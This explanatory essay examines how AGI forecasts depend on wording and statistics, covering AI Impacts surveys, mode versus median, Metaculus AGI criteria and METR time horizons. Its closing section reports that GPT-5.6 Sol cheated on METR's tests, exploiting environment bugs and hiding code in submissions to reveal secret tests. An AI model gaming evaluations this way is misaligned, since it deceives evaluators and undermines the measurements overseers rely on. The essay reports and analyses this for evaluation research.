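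Quoting 2047 as a date for AGI raises the same difficulty. Sarma and colleagues cite the survey's HLMI date as evidence about AGI timelines, while noting that the two ideas are related but not identical. Their AGI covers only *most* economically valuable work, so a researcher who expects HLMI in 2047 should expect AGI in this sense sooner, but the HLMI date alone doesn't show how much sooner.

### How AI Impacts asked

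AI Impacts invited people who had published in the previous year at six leading AI research venues, and 2,778 of them took part. It told them to ignore anything at which being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". So HLMI arrives when machines could do the work, even if nobody uses them.

The HLMI forecast combines answers from 1,714 respondents. A separate group of 774 gave dates for the full automation of labor (FAOL), the point when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both groups received the same instructions about juries and feasibility. But the FAOL group first estimated when four jobs would become automatable: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. They also named a job they expected to be among the last to become automatable.

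The survey assigned questions at random, so the two groups should have held similar views on average. A common complaint is that the sample was skewed. Only about 15 percent of the invited researchers responded, and a reader who replied to Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) suspected that people unconcerned about AI had been less likely to open it. Grace and colleagues found that most of the groups they compared had responded at similar rates. Even if the reader is right, a skewed sample would affect both dates and would not explain the 69-year gap between two random groups drawn from it.

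Each respondent gave three points, for example a 10 percent chance in 5 years, 50 percent in 20 and 90 percent in 60. AI Impacts fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's points, averaged the curves, and found the year in which the average reached 50 percent. A minority of respondents can change that year substantially. If four people in ten see almost no chance of full automation this century, the other six must average about 83 percent for the overall average to reach 50 percent.

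Averaging may widen the gap between the two forecasts, but it doesn't create it. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that in AI Impacts' 2016 survey, the median answer put a 50 percent chance of full automation 100 years away, while the combined forecast put a 50 percent chance of HLMI 45 years away. The two forecasts are also much closer at low probabilities. In 2023, researchers gave HLMI a 10 percent chance by 2027 and full automation a 10 percent chance by 2037. Someone preparing for an early arrival who used the wrong question would therefore be off by ten years, compared with 69 years for the 50 percent forecasts.

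### Why the order is puzzling

An occupation looks like a bundle of tasks. If a machine does every task in nursing better and more cheaply than a nurse, it should be able to do the nurse's job. In that case HLMI guarantees full automation, and for any year *t*:

P(FAOL by *t*) ≥ P(HLMI by *t*)

Full automation could even come first, since people do many tasks that belong to no occupation. The researchers' answers run the other way.

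Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, calls the gap between the two dates the weirdest part of the survey. He asks whether respondents really expect society to have AI that does everything better than people and then leave it unused for several generations. Even such a delay would not explain the gap, because under AI Impacts' wording a machine counts even if nobody uses it.

Grace and colleagues say they don't know what accounts for the difference. They offer some possible explanations, and an earlier preprint with the same title, by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), has a longer list.

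One possible explanation for the gap is that respondents read "full automation of labor" (FAOL) as a forecast about actual workplaces, despite the instruction. Sarma and colleagues, who specialize in AI forecasting, make this mistake when they write that the FAOL estimate "requires not just capability but also economic deployment", so busy respondents could have made it too. But even a delay in adoption as long as the one with factory electrification would explain at most 40 years of the 69-year gap.

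The questions about particular jobs may also have changed how people thought. Someone who has just pictured a surgeon at work, and then searched for the job that will hold out longest, may become more cautious about "all occupations". The HLMI group had the same logical reason to look for a holdout, since "every task" includes the hardest one, but nobody prompted them to do so. Other answers suggest that they didn't look very hard. Respondents put an even chance of AI solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, 27 years away. That is three years *later* than HLMI, which is supposed to cover every task. (One could reply that human workers don't normally solve such problems either.)

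Physical work is a weaker explanation for the gap. The preprint suggests that people may have thought of hands-on work when they considered occupations but not when they considered tasks. Yet respondents expected AI to be able to install the electrical wiring in a new home within 17 years, well before HLMI. The FAOL group most often named computer and mathematical work among the last jobs to be automated, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77 and healthcare practitioners with 56. If they had seen physical work as the main obstacle, they would probably have named plumbers and roofers more often. However, many respondents do computer and mathematical work themselves and may have overrated how hard it is to automate.

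The two questions also rested on different assumptions. AI Impacts told only the HLMI group to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". The FAOL group could allow for wars or economic collapse. This should make their date later, but it would explain the whole gap only if they expected disruption likely enough and long enough to add about seven decades.

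Finally, respondents may think a job is more than a list of tasks. A hospital manager has to decide what needs doing, keep track of it for months, and notice when a plan has stopped working. Someone who takes "task" to mean a short assignment with clear instructions will leave all of that out of HLMI and count it under full automation. The two forecasts would then be consistent, because they would be about different events. The definition of HLMI doesn't support this narrow sense of "task", since noticing a failing plan is also something people do, but respondents may have answered using the word's ordinary sense.

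Random assignment shows that the differences between the two sets of questions together moved the date, but not which difference was responsible. AI Impacts could find out by varying one feature at a time. It could ask half of the HLMI group the job questions first, and give half of the FAOL group the assumption that science continues undisrupted. If the job questions alone pushed the HLMI date toward 2116, the definitions would matter less than what respondents had just been thinking about.

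My own guess would be too broad to be useful, but another estimate from the same survey is closer to the HLMI group's answer. AI Impacts asked researchers how far their own area of AI had come toward human-level performance since they began working in it, and extended that rate forward. The median projection was 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL. The comparison is limited because the projection doesn't account for any acceleration and covers one area at a time rather than everything at once.

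### Asking for a year or for a probability

Forecasts also depend on whether people answer in years or in probabilities, even when the event is the same. AI Impacts asked half of its respondents how many years it would take for the chance of the event to reach 10, 50 and 90 percent. It asked the other half how likely the event was within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. Both sets of answers describe the same probability curve, so someone who thinks HLMI has an even chance of arriving within 20 years should answer "20 years" to the first question and "50 percent" to the second.

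The two halves gave different forecasts. The combined forecast from researchers who supplied years reached a 50 percent chance of HLMI after 17 years, in 2040, while the one from those who supplied probabilities reached it after 34 years, in 2057. AI Impacts had seen the same pattern in 2016 and 2022. In the preprint, Grace and colleagues say they don't know which form is more accurate, so they weight both equally, which gives 2047.

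A journalist could therefore present 2040, 2047, 2057 or 2116, all from a single survey, as the year by which researchers give machines an even chance of outperforming people at everything. Sarma and colleagues put the effect of framing within one definition at 10 to 15 years, slightly less than the 17 here. Framing can't explain the gap between HLMI and FAOL, because the combined forecast for each event includes both framings.

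### How the dates moved between surveys

AI Impacts has run the survey four times. It collected the latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The table's dates for that round come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results.

| Survey | Respondents | HLMI, 50% chance | FAOL, 50% chance | Years away (HLMI, FAOL) |
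|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 45, 120 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 38, 142 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 24, 93 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 18, 74 |

(Portfolio gives 2059 for HLMI in the 2022 survey, which was the figure AI Impacts first reported. Small changes to its code and data cleaning later moved it to 2060.)

The gap between the two events shrank from 104 years in 2022 to 56 in 2024 because the forecast time to each fell by roughly half. Researchers were not beginning to treat the events alike. Measured from the date of each survey, full automation was 3.7 times as far away as HLMI in 2022, 3.9 times in 2023 and 4.1 times in 2024. According to Portfolio, the survey team still says the reason for the gap is unclear.

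Between 2022 and 2023, the HLMI date came forward by 13 years, while forecasts for specific tasks hardly moved. For the 32 tasks in both surveys, such as folding laundry or writing a good high school history essay, the 50 percent date came forward by an average of one year. Most of those tasks were already less than ten years away, so they had less room to move. Even so, the earlier date for "every task" did not come from a steady run of earlier dates for particular tasks. Of the 18 tasks that AI Impacts had also asked about in 2016, researchers had since moved 15 *later*, while they moved HLMI 14 years earlier.

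Researchers gave the answers behind the 2024 figures more than 18 months before AI Impacts published them, and long before GPT-6 Astra. About 10 percent of the 19,874 invitations got a response. The authors think the sample probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, which have been publishing less at the venues AI Impacts draws its names from.

### How much disagreement remains when the wording is fixed

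In these surveys, the largest effect of wording came from asking about occupations instead of tasks, which changed the forecast by 69 years. Changing the form of the answer made the next largest difference, 17 years. The difference by place of study was smaller. According to the preprint, respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than others who answered the same question.

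Those figures can't show what percentage of the disagreement is "due to wording", because they compare group averages and leave out the spread within each group. Grace and colleagues report that individual forecasts of HLMI covered a wide range in both 2022 and 2023. They also warn that the confidence interval was narrower in 2023 because there were more respondents, not because their forecasts converged. When AI Impacts asked 671 researchers how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the date of HLMI, 46 percent said "a moderate amount" and 10 percent said "a lot".

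This supports the view of Sarma and colleagues, drawn from a review of forecasting methods, that substantial disagreement persists when definitions and information are held constant. But it is hard to ensure that everyone interprets a definition the same way. Respondents to the FAOL question all read the same sentence, and some may still have answered about adoption.

People also disagree on narrower questions that avoid these terms. In the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, experts expected generative AI to assist 18 percent of American working hours by 2030, while the public's median estimate was 10 percent, according to Portfolio. The public expected less progress than the experts in 71 percent of the forecasts.

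A small poll from October 2026 shows how much people can disagree even when they are given the same definition. Cybernews, a technology publication, asked 103 researchers about AI that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 23 of them (22.3 percent) think such AI already exists, while four (3.9 percent) think it can't be built. Some may have disagreed about how wide "a wide range" is, and others about what current systems can do, but their dates alone aren't enough to tell these disagreements apart.

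## What does a stated AGI date say?

People who work on AI often say "My timeline is two years," but nobody could check that claim as stated. The speaker hasn't said which event she means, and the AI Impacts surveys show that asking about occupations instead of tasks can move a forecast by decades. She also hasn't said whether two years is her most likely date, the date by which she gives the event a 50% chance, or an average. She may or may not be assuming that no war or regulation gets in the way. She may have reached the number through her own reasoning alone, or adjusted it because other informed people disagree with her.

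Koby Lewis wrote the LessWrong post *What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?* (April 2026) after being confused about what such a timeline means. According to the automated summary in PulseAugur's *AI experts clarify AGI timeline definitions, favoring median over mean*, Lewis thinks the median or another percentile is a more common and practical choice than the expected value, which is undefined if AGI might never arrive.

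Scott Alexander's forecast in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* is much easier to check. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25 percent chance by 2027, 50 percent by 2034 and 75 percent by 2045. He separately gives a 50 percent chance that AI will actually be doing half of those jobs less than ten years after AGI arrives. A journalist could accurately quote any of the three years, as long as they included its percentage.

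### Mode, median and mean

Suppose the woman with the two-year timeline wrote down her whole forecast.

| Years from now | Chance of AGI in each year | Total by the end of the period |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 8% |
| 2 | 14% | 22% |
| 3 | 13% | 35% |
| 4 | 10% | 45% |
| 5 | 5% | 50% |
| 6 to 10 | 3% | 65% |
| 11 to 30 | 1% | 85% |
| 31 to 40 | 0.5% | 90% |
| Never | | the remaining 10% |

Her mode, the single most likely year, is year 2. She can therefore honestly say "two years" even though she thinks there is a 78 percent chance that AGI takes longer or never comes. Her median is five years, because the cumulative probability reaches 50 percent in year 5.

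To get a mean, we multiply each year by its probability and add the results. This works only for the 90 percent of cases in which AGI arrives:

E[T | AGI arrives] = Σ t · P(T = t) / P(AGI arrives) = 8.475 / 0.9 ≈ 9.4 years

The whole forecast has no such mean, because "never" isn't a number of years. Counting it as 100 years would give a mean of about 18 years, and counting it as 1,000 would give about 108. The median doesn't have this problem unless the chance of "never" reaches 50 percent, but it still depends on whether she includes that chance. If she considers only the cases in which AGI arrives, her median falls from five years to four.

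Real forecasts are often lopsided in this way. Alexander's 25 percent date is seven years before his median, and his 75 percent date is eleven years after it.

A lopsided forecast also makes forecasters appear to change their minds. Suppose two years go by without AGI and the woman learns nothing else. She removes the 22 percent she had put on those years and scales up the rest to total 100 percent. Her median moves from year 5 to year 9, which is now seven years away rather than the original five. A newspaper could report that she had pushed her forecast back by four years, although the new date follows from the forecast she had already made.

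### The year in the title of *AI 2027*

Newspapers made a related mistake in early 2026. *AI 2027* is a scenario, published in April 2025 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, in which AI automates AI research and soon far exceeds human abilities. When the group released a new model of AI progress at the end of 2025, The Guardian ran the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the group complained that several newspapers had wrongly implied that it was once confident of 2027, and had compared an old mode with newer figures of a different kind.

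The table gives AGI dates for two of the scenario's authors, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland. They define AGI as AI that at least matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| | April 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's most likely year | 2027 | 2029 |
| Kokotajlo's median | 2028 | December 2030 |
| Lifland's median | 2031 | January 2035 |

Comparing Kokotajlo's old mode with his new median gives a delay of three to four years, but his mode moved by two years and his median by roughly two and a half. The newspapers correctly reported that the authors now expected AGI later, but they exaggerated the change.

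The Guardian, The Independent and the Daily Mirror compared the old mode with a third kind of figure, the model's output when every parameter is set to its median. This can differ from the median of the model's simulations. Suppose AGI requires two independent breakthroughs, each with an even chance of happening within five years. With both set to their medians, AGI arrives in five years. But the chance that both happen by then is only 25 percent, so the true median is later. The website also showed Lifland's parameters by default, and reporters mistook the result for Kokotajlo's view.

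Even careful readers can confuse a forecast's mode (its most likely year) with its median. One reader asked AI Futures Project why it expected a superhuman coder (an AI better than the best human programmers) later than AGI, and it replied, "The first is a mode. The second is a median." The same exchange gives 2028 as Lifland's most likely year for AGI and 2029 as Kokotajlo's. Lifland's median, however, is about four years later than Kokotajlo's, so which of them has "shorter timelines" depends on the statistic used.

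The group accepts some of the blame because it had not reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently. The title *AI 2027* also added to the confusion, since Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the authors began drafting in January 2024 but had moved to 2028 by the time they published. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland says the authors tried to write what they thought was most likely, and that "we could debate about whether that means the median or the mode".

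The mode, or single most likely year, is a reasonable choice for a scenario because the story has to happen in a particular year. But most of the probability may lie after that year, so the mode is a poor choice for someone who has to plan around one date.

### A model's output and a person's forecast

Forecasters' own dates can differ from the dates their models give. In April 2025, two versions of the AI Futures Project's model gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder. Lifland's own median was 2030, because he thought the model might be flawed or leave something out. By January 2026, he expected coding to be automated about a year and a half later than the newer model predicted. But he expected AGI about a year and a half earlier than it predicted, because he thought the model underestimated how quickly AI would improve after automating coding. The group calls the adjusted numbers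 "all-things-considered" forecasts.

A forecaster can also adjust for other people's opinions. If her own reasoning points to 2030 and a colleague she trusts equally says 2040, she might report 2035. Alexander does something similar when he leaves room for dates after 2045 partly because some smart people think they are possible. Adjusting like this is sensible for someone making a decision, but it can distort combined survey results. If ten respondents have all moved their forecasts toward the same influential forecaster, the survey counts his opinion in all ten answers. To collect independent evidence, a survey should ask what respondents thought before they heard other people's opinions.

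Forecasters can give very different dates even when the event and the statistic are fixed. In *AI Timelines*, a 2023 discussion, three people who had each spent hundreds of hours on the subject gave their median time until AI could automate 99 percent of fully remote jobs. Kokotajlo said 4 years, Ajeya Cotra said 13, and Ege Erdil said 40.

### What the forecast takes for granted

A date may refer to when AGI becomes possible, when someone builds it, or when the public finds out. AI Impacts asked respondents about feasibility. Metaculus asks when a system will be "devised, tested, and publicly announced", which could be months after it first works in a laboratory.

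Forecasters may also exclude futures in which a war or another catastrophe stops AI development first, or in which governments or companies deliberately slow it down. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI by 2030 a 40 percent chance if nobody slows development, and gives a 30 percent chance to a slowdown long enough to rule out 2030. Her overall chance of AGI by 2030 is then 28 percent (0.7 × 0.4). Both numbers are correct, but a reader who sees both and doesn't know that the first assumes no slowdown could think she had changed her mind.

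Forecasters could easily leave out slowdowns when no leading company had stopped training for safety reasons. In August 2026, OpenAI said it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and the Associated Press reported that in September it paused training of its latest models until it had additional safeguards. One company's pause needn't delay AGI by much if its competitors continue, but forecasters now have to say whether they allow for longer pauses by more companies. The AI Futures Project makes its forecasts conditional on AI progressing as fast as is technically feasible. Its dates could therefore be right about what was technically feasible even if a pause delayed AGI by years.

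Metaculus' AGI questions have no such condition. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* includes strong US regulation, a war over Taiwan and a collapse in funding among the factors that users list as affecting the date of the "first general AI system". A Metaculus median and an AI Futures Project median therefore shouldn't go on one chart without a note about this difference.

Conditional forecasts can also mislead people who want to know what a policy would do. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* distinguishes forecasts of what will happen *if* an event occurs from forecasts of what the event would *cause*. The two differ for a pause because governments are more likely to order one when AI is advancing quickly. Here is an invented example, with fast and slow progress equally likely:

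| | Fast progress | Slow progress |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a pause | 60% | 10% |
| AGI by 2030 without a pause | 80% | 10% |
| AGI by 2030 with a pause | 40% | 5% |

A pause halves the chance of AGI in both columns. But the overall chance of AGI by 2030 is 35 percent given a pause and 32 percent given no pause, because most pauses happen when progress is fast. Someone who read these conditional probabilities as causal forecasts would wrongly conclude that pausing makes AGI by 2030 more likely.

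### An Atari game and a model car

Metaculus runs two of the most quoted AGI forecasts, and their resolution criteria define exactly what each one predicts. The easier question is Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020). Its original title, given in Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, lacked the word "weakly". According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, said in February 2026 that models had met three of the question's four requirements.

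| Requirement for "weakly general" AI | Model that Mollick credits |
|---|---|
| Reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Prize's silver medal | GPT-4.5 |
| Score 90 percent on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge | GPT-3 |
| Reach the 75th percentile of students on the SAT's mathematics section, from images of the pages | GPT-4 |
| Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | None |

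The Loebner Prize, a contest for programs that imitate human conversation, no longer runs, so somebody has to judge what it would have accepted. In 2021, Metaculus asked when the contest would award its silver medal, and eventually resolved the question as "Ambiguous". The Winograd test involves identifying what a pronoun refers to in sentences that require common sense, such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big."

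Mollick credits three different models, but the question requires a single "unified" system. That system must, for instance, be able to explain its answer to an SAT problem and describe its progress in the game, so that a combination of specialized programs can't qualify. A recent model could probably do the first three tasks by itself, leaving only the game.

In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game from the 1980s, the player has to find keys and avoid traps over long stretches without scoring. The AI must learn from what is on the screen, and the limit on how much it can practice makes this an important test. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that current models can learn unfamiliar games quickly, but those games are turn-based, while *Montezuma's Revenge* requires timing. It is hard to tell whether the models can't do it or few people have seriously tried, as with Angry Birds.

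Under the original Metaculus rules, a "confident credible statement" from a system's developers that it meets the criteria is enough to resolve the question. If there is a dispute, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses vote on the outcome. The original rules also required that the system's training data contain fewer than ten SAT exams, which would have been hard to show for a model trained on much of the internet. Metaculus has since dropped that limit, and an edit like this can make the forecast date earlier without any progress in AI.

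One user of the play-money site Manifold bet "no" on *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* because of two details in the criteria, the Atari game and the "unified system" rule. When that market opened, the Metaculus forecast for weakly general AI was October 18, 2025.

The harder question, about the "first general AI system", also has four requirements:

- *Conversation.* The system must reliably pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try hard to unmask it. One demonstration is enough if Metaculus' administrators consider the test well designed. No result has settled this.
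- *Robotics.* Given a suitable robot body and written instructions, it must assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent. This is the clearest obstacle.
- *Knowledge.* It must average at least 90 percent on a large set of questions from many academic subjects, known as MMLU. OpenAI reported a score above 90 percent for its o1 model in 2024, so models have probably met this one.
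- *Programming.* It must solve problems from a benchmark called APPS on its first answer. A review summarized by Longterm Wiki found models lagging in coding as well as robotics, but they have improved a great deal at coding since then.

An AI could do nearly all office work without resolving this question, because it couldn't assemble the car. An AI could also pass all four tests and still be unable to hold a job. According to the same review, such a system may not act independently enough to replace workers. In Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, traders gave a 76 percent chance that the market's creator would not feel comfortable calling the system that resolves the Metaculus question AGI. The market is tiny, and its outcome depends on one person's judgment.

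Metaculus' medians have moved around a good deal.

| Date | Weakly general AI | First general AI system |
|---|---|---|
| August 31, 2025 | April 19, 2027 | |
| October 30, 2025 | October 17, 2027 | June 2033 |
| March 15, 2026 | | September 2032 |
| July 26, 2026 | August 23, 2028 | October 2032 |
| October 26, 2026 | September 3, 2027 | November 8, 2030 |

Both dates moved earlier between July and October 2026, the period in which OpenAI released Astra, though the medians alone don't show why. The "weakly general" date tracked general ability poorly, since it was more than four months later in October 2026 than in August 2025, despite large advances in between. Most of those advances couldn't count toward the question because, according to Mollick, models up to GPT-4.5, from early 2025, had already met every requirement except the game.

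The latest forecasts are lopsided too. The middle half of the "weakly general" forecast runs from September 23, 2026, to November 1, 2029, according to Metaculus, and for the "first general AI system" it runs from March 2028 to October 2036. The earliest of these dates had already passed when Metaculus displayed it. That may reflect outdated forecasts, but a past date could also be correct, because the question resolves to the date when the winning system and its abilities became public, and a later ruling could pick a model that already exists. In August 2025, Metaculus also showed 2.3 percent of the "weakly general" forecast falling after the year 2200.

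Manifold's copy of the harder question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, displays an expected value, 2036, instead of a median. It can give a mean only because its scale seems to end at 2100. Comparing 2036 with Metaculus' 2030 would repeat the mistake newspapers made with *AI 2027*.

Metaculus users also expect a median of 28 months between weak AGI and the first superintelligent AI. Adding that to September 2027 gives January 2030, ten months before the median date for the first general AI system. Medians can't strictly be added this way, and far fewer people answered the superintelligence question. But the order makes some sense if forecasters think a superintelligence could exist before anyone has shown an AI building a model Ferrari, as the general AI question requires.

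## Can the length of tasks AI completes replace AGI as a forecasting target?

The Metaculus questions treat AGI as all or nothing, so a single unmet requirement, such as assembling a model car, can delay the answer for years. Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, suggested a sliding scale instead in *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023). He calls a system a "t-AGI" if it beats most human experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t for each task. The AI has no time limit.

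A 1-second AGI would recognize objects and spot ungrammatical sentences. A 1-hour AGI would diagnose patients and write short articles, and a 1-month AGI would found a startup or write an operating system. Ngo thinks a 1-year AGI would beat people at basically everything, since people can almost always split a longer project into parts. He also defines a (t, n)-AGI, which beats any group of n people working together for time t. By "superintelligence" he typically means a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI.

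Ngo thought the systems of 2023 were 1-second AGIs, close to 1-minute AGIs, and a couple of years away from 1-hour AGIs. He also listed ten developments he considered more likely than not by the end of 2025, and the results were mixed. AI could design and write whole apps by then, as he expected. He expected it to beat any human at any computer task a typical office worker can do in ten minutes, which a single counterexample would refute. Nine months before the deadline, METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) described models as unable to do even low-skill remote assistant work reliably, so that prediction probably failed. Other predictions, such as AI writing award-winning short stories, need a judge, and Ngo didn't name one.

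In the comments, Daniel Kokotajlo asked when AI would work coherently for several days. Ngo gave a "very haphazard" answer of six to seven years, assuming that t grows tenfold every 18 months, or about 4.6-fold a year. Kokotajlo expected t to grow slowly at first and then faster, partly because AI would start to speed up AI research. The best available measure has so far followed Kokotajlo's pattern, growing about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year afterwards, according to *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from 2026. But the measure covers mostly software and requires success only half the time, a much weaker condition than Ngo's.

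### How METR measures a time horizon

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models. Its time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, credit Ngo with the idea and describe the method:

1. *Collect tasks.* The original suite had 170. In one of the short ones, the model picks out a shell script from four file names, which takes a person three seconds. In one of the eight-hour tasks, it has to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.
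2. *Time people.* Professionals with about five years' experience attempt the tasks. They know the field but not the particular project. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts.
3. *Run the models.* Each model attempts each task about eight times, and software marks every attempt as a success or a failure.
4. *Fit a curve.* A logistic curve relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the task's length.

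The formula for the curve is

p(success) = σ(β · (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

Here t is the task's length, h is the model's 50 percent horizon, and β sets how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero and p is 50 percent.

METR gave Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, a 50 percent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on this suite and an 80 percent horizon of only 27 minutes. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with one of the method's developers, rounds the 50 percent horizon to 4 hours 50 minutes. The two horizons determine the curve. Since σ(x) is 0.8 when x is 1.386, β must be 1.386 / ln(289/27), or about 0.585. The curve predicts that Opus 4.5 succeeds at 71 percent of one-hour tasks, 43 percent of eight-hour tasks and 28 percent of 24-hour tasks.

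The hours in a time horizon are always the time a person takes to do the task. A model with a five-hour horizon may finish a five-hour task in minutes, and the horizon doesn't measure how long the model can keep working.

### Where the series stands

The table combines figures from Kwa and colleagues, Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), and The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. METR changed its task suite in January 2026, so the earlier and later entries aren't strictly comparable.

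| Model | Released | 50 percent horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | About 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Early 2026 | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | No reliable figure |

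Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon doubled every 207 days from 2019 to early 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. In its Time Horizon 1.1 update, METR (2026) expanded the suite to 228 tasks and found a similar doubling time of 196 days since 2019. But the doubling time was 131 days when METR counted only models released since 2023, and 89 days when it counted only those released since 2024.

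The choice of period greatly affects a forecast. Going from Opus 4.6's 12 hours to a working month (167 hours) takes 3.8 doublings. AI would reach a working month in January 2027 if each doubling took 89 days, and in April 2028 if each took 207 days.

The growth rate, at least, is fairly robust to errors in the human completion times. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with more uncertainty about how long people take. The doubling time always changed by less than 10 percent, whereas a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the horizon doubles every four months, that factor shifts a forecast by only about five months.

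Equal multiples of task length also may not represent equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that 2-minute tasks are nearly as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This doesn't explain the recent acceleration, because the best models had passed 30 minutes by the end of 2024 and the fastest growth came after that.

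METR's longest tasks are the weakest part of the evidence. The newer suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and relied on estimates for the rest. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks, so the suite gives little evidence of where its ability ends. "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," David Rein of METR wrote, as Lee reports. Choices in the analysis also matter more as models solve more of the suite. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered the 50 percent horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent.

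Timing people on longer tasks is expensive. *BRIDGE* (2026) proposes using AI models' performance to estimate how long people would take, after calibrating on tasks with known human times. That would be cheaper, but it assumes the relationship between how long a task takes people and how hard it is for AI also holds for new kinds of work, which a skeptic doubts.

Ajeya Cotra's 2026 forecast of AI's time horizon is far clearer than a date for AGI, but METR's suite had too few long tasks to test it well. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recounts that in January her median for the best 50 percent horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th of 40. By early March, after Opus 4.6, she thought this was much too conservative. METR considers readings above 16 hours unreliable, and only five of its 228 tasks were that long, so the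 suite could barely distinguish her 20th percentile from her 80th. Sarma and colleagues suggest rethinking longer timelines once AI can complete multiweek software projects by itself, but METR's tasks were also too short to detect that.

METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds in the rest of its title that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on MIT Technology Review, reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially but models are worse at judgment than at coding. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful.

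### Five hours or 27 minutes?

Opus 4.5's two horizons differ by a factor of almost eleven, compared with the factor of four to six that Kwa and colleagues found for earlier models. The shorter horizon is more relevant to someone who wants AI to do a job unsupervised, but even that allows one failure in five. Extending the curve to 99 percent would give a horizon of about seven seconds. That figure isn't reliable, because METR doesn't have enough data to measure very high success rates, but it shows how much the claim that a model "can do five-hour tasks" depends on the success rate.

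The size of the gap also suggests that length is an imperfect measure of difficulty. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) considers a simple model in which an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task. Under this model, the agent's 80 percent horizon would be about a third of its 50 percent horizon, or 93 minutes for Opus 4.5. The measured 27 minutes is much lower, probably because tasks of the same length vary so much in difficulty. Opus 4.5 fails at some quick tasks and succeeds at some very long ones.

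A horizon averages over a model's uneven abilities, the same unevenness that made "AGI" a poor term. Two models could have the same 50 percent horizon and fail at different tasks, just as two models could have the same Hendrycks score with different strengths and weaknesses.

### When the model cheats

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed the secret tests. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) gives three estimates of Sol's time horizon.

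| How METR treats the cheating attempts | 50 percent horizon |
|---|---|
| As failures (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours (interval of 13 to 11,400) |
| As successes | Over 270 hours |

The middle figure is so uncertain because excluding the cheating attempts removed the data for several of the longest tasks. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

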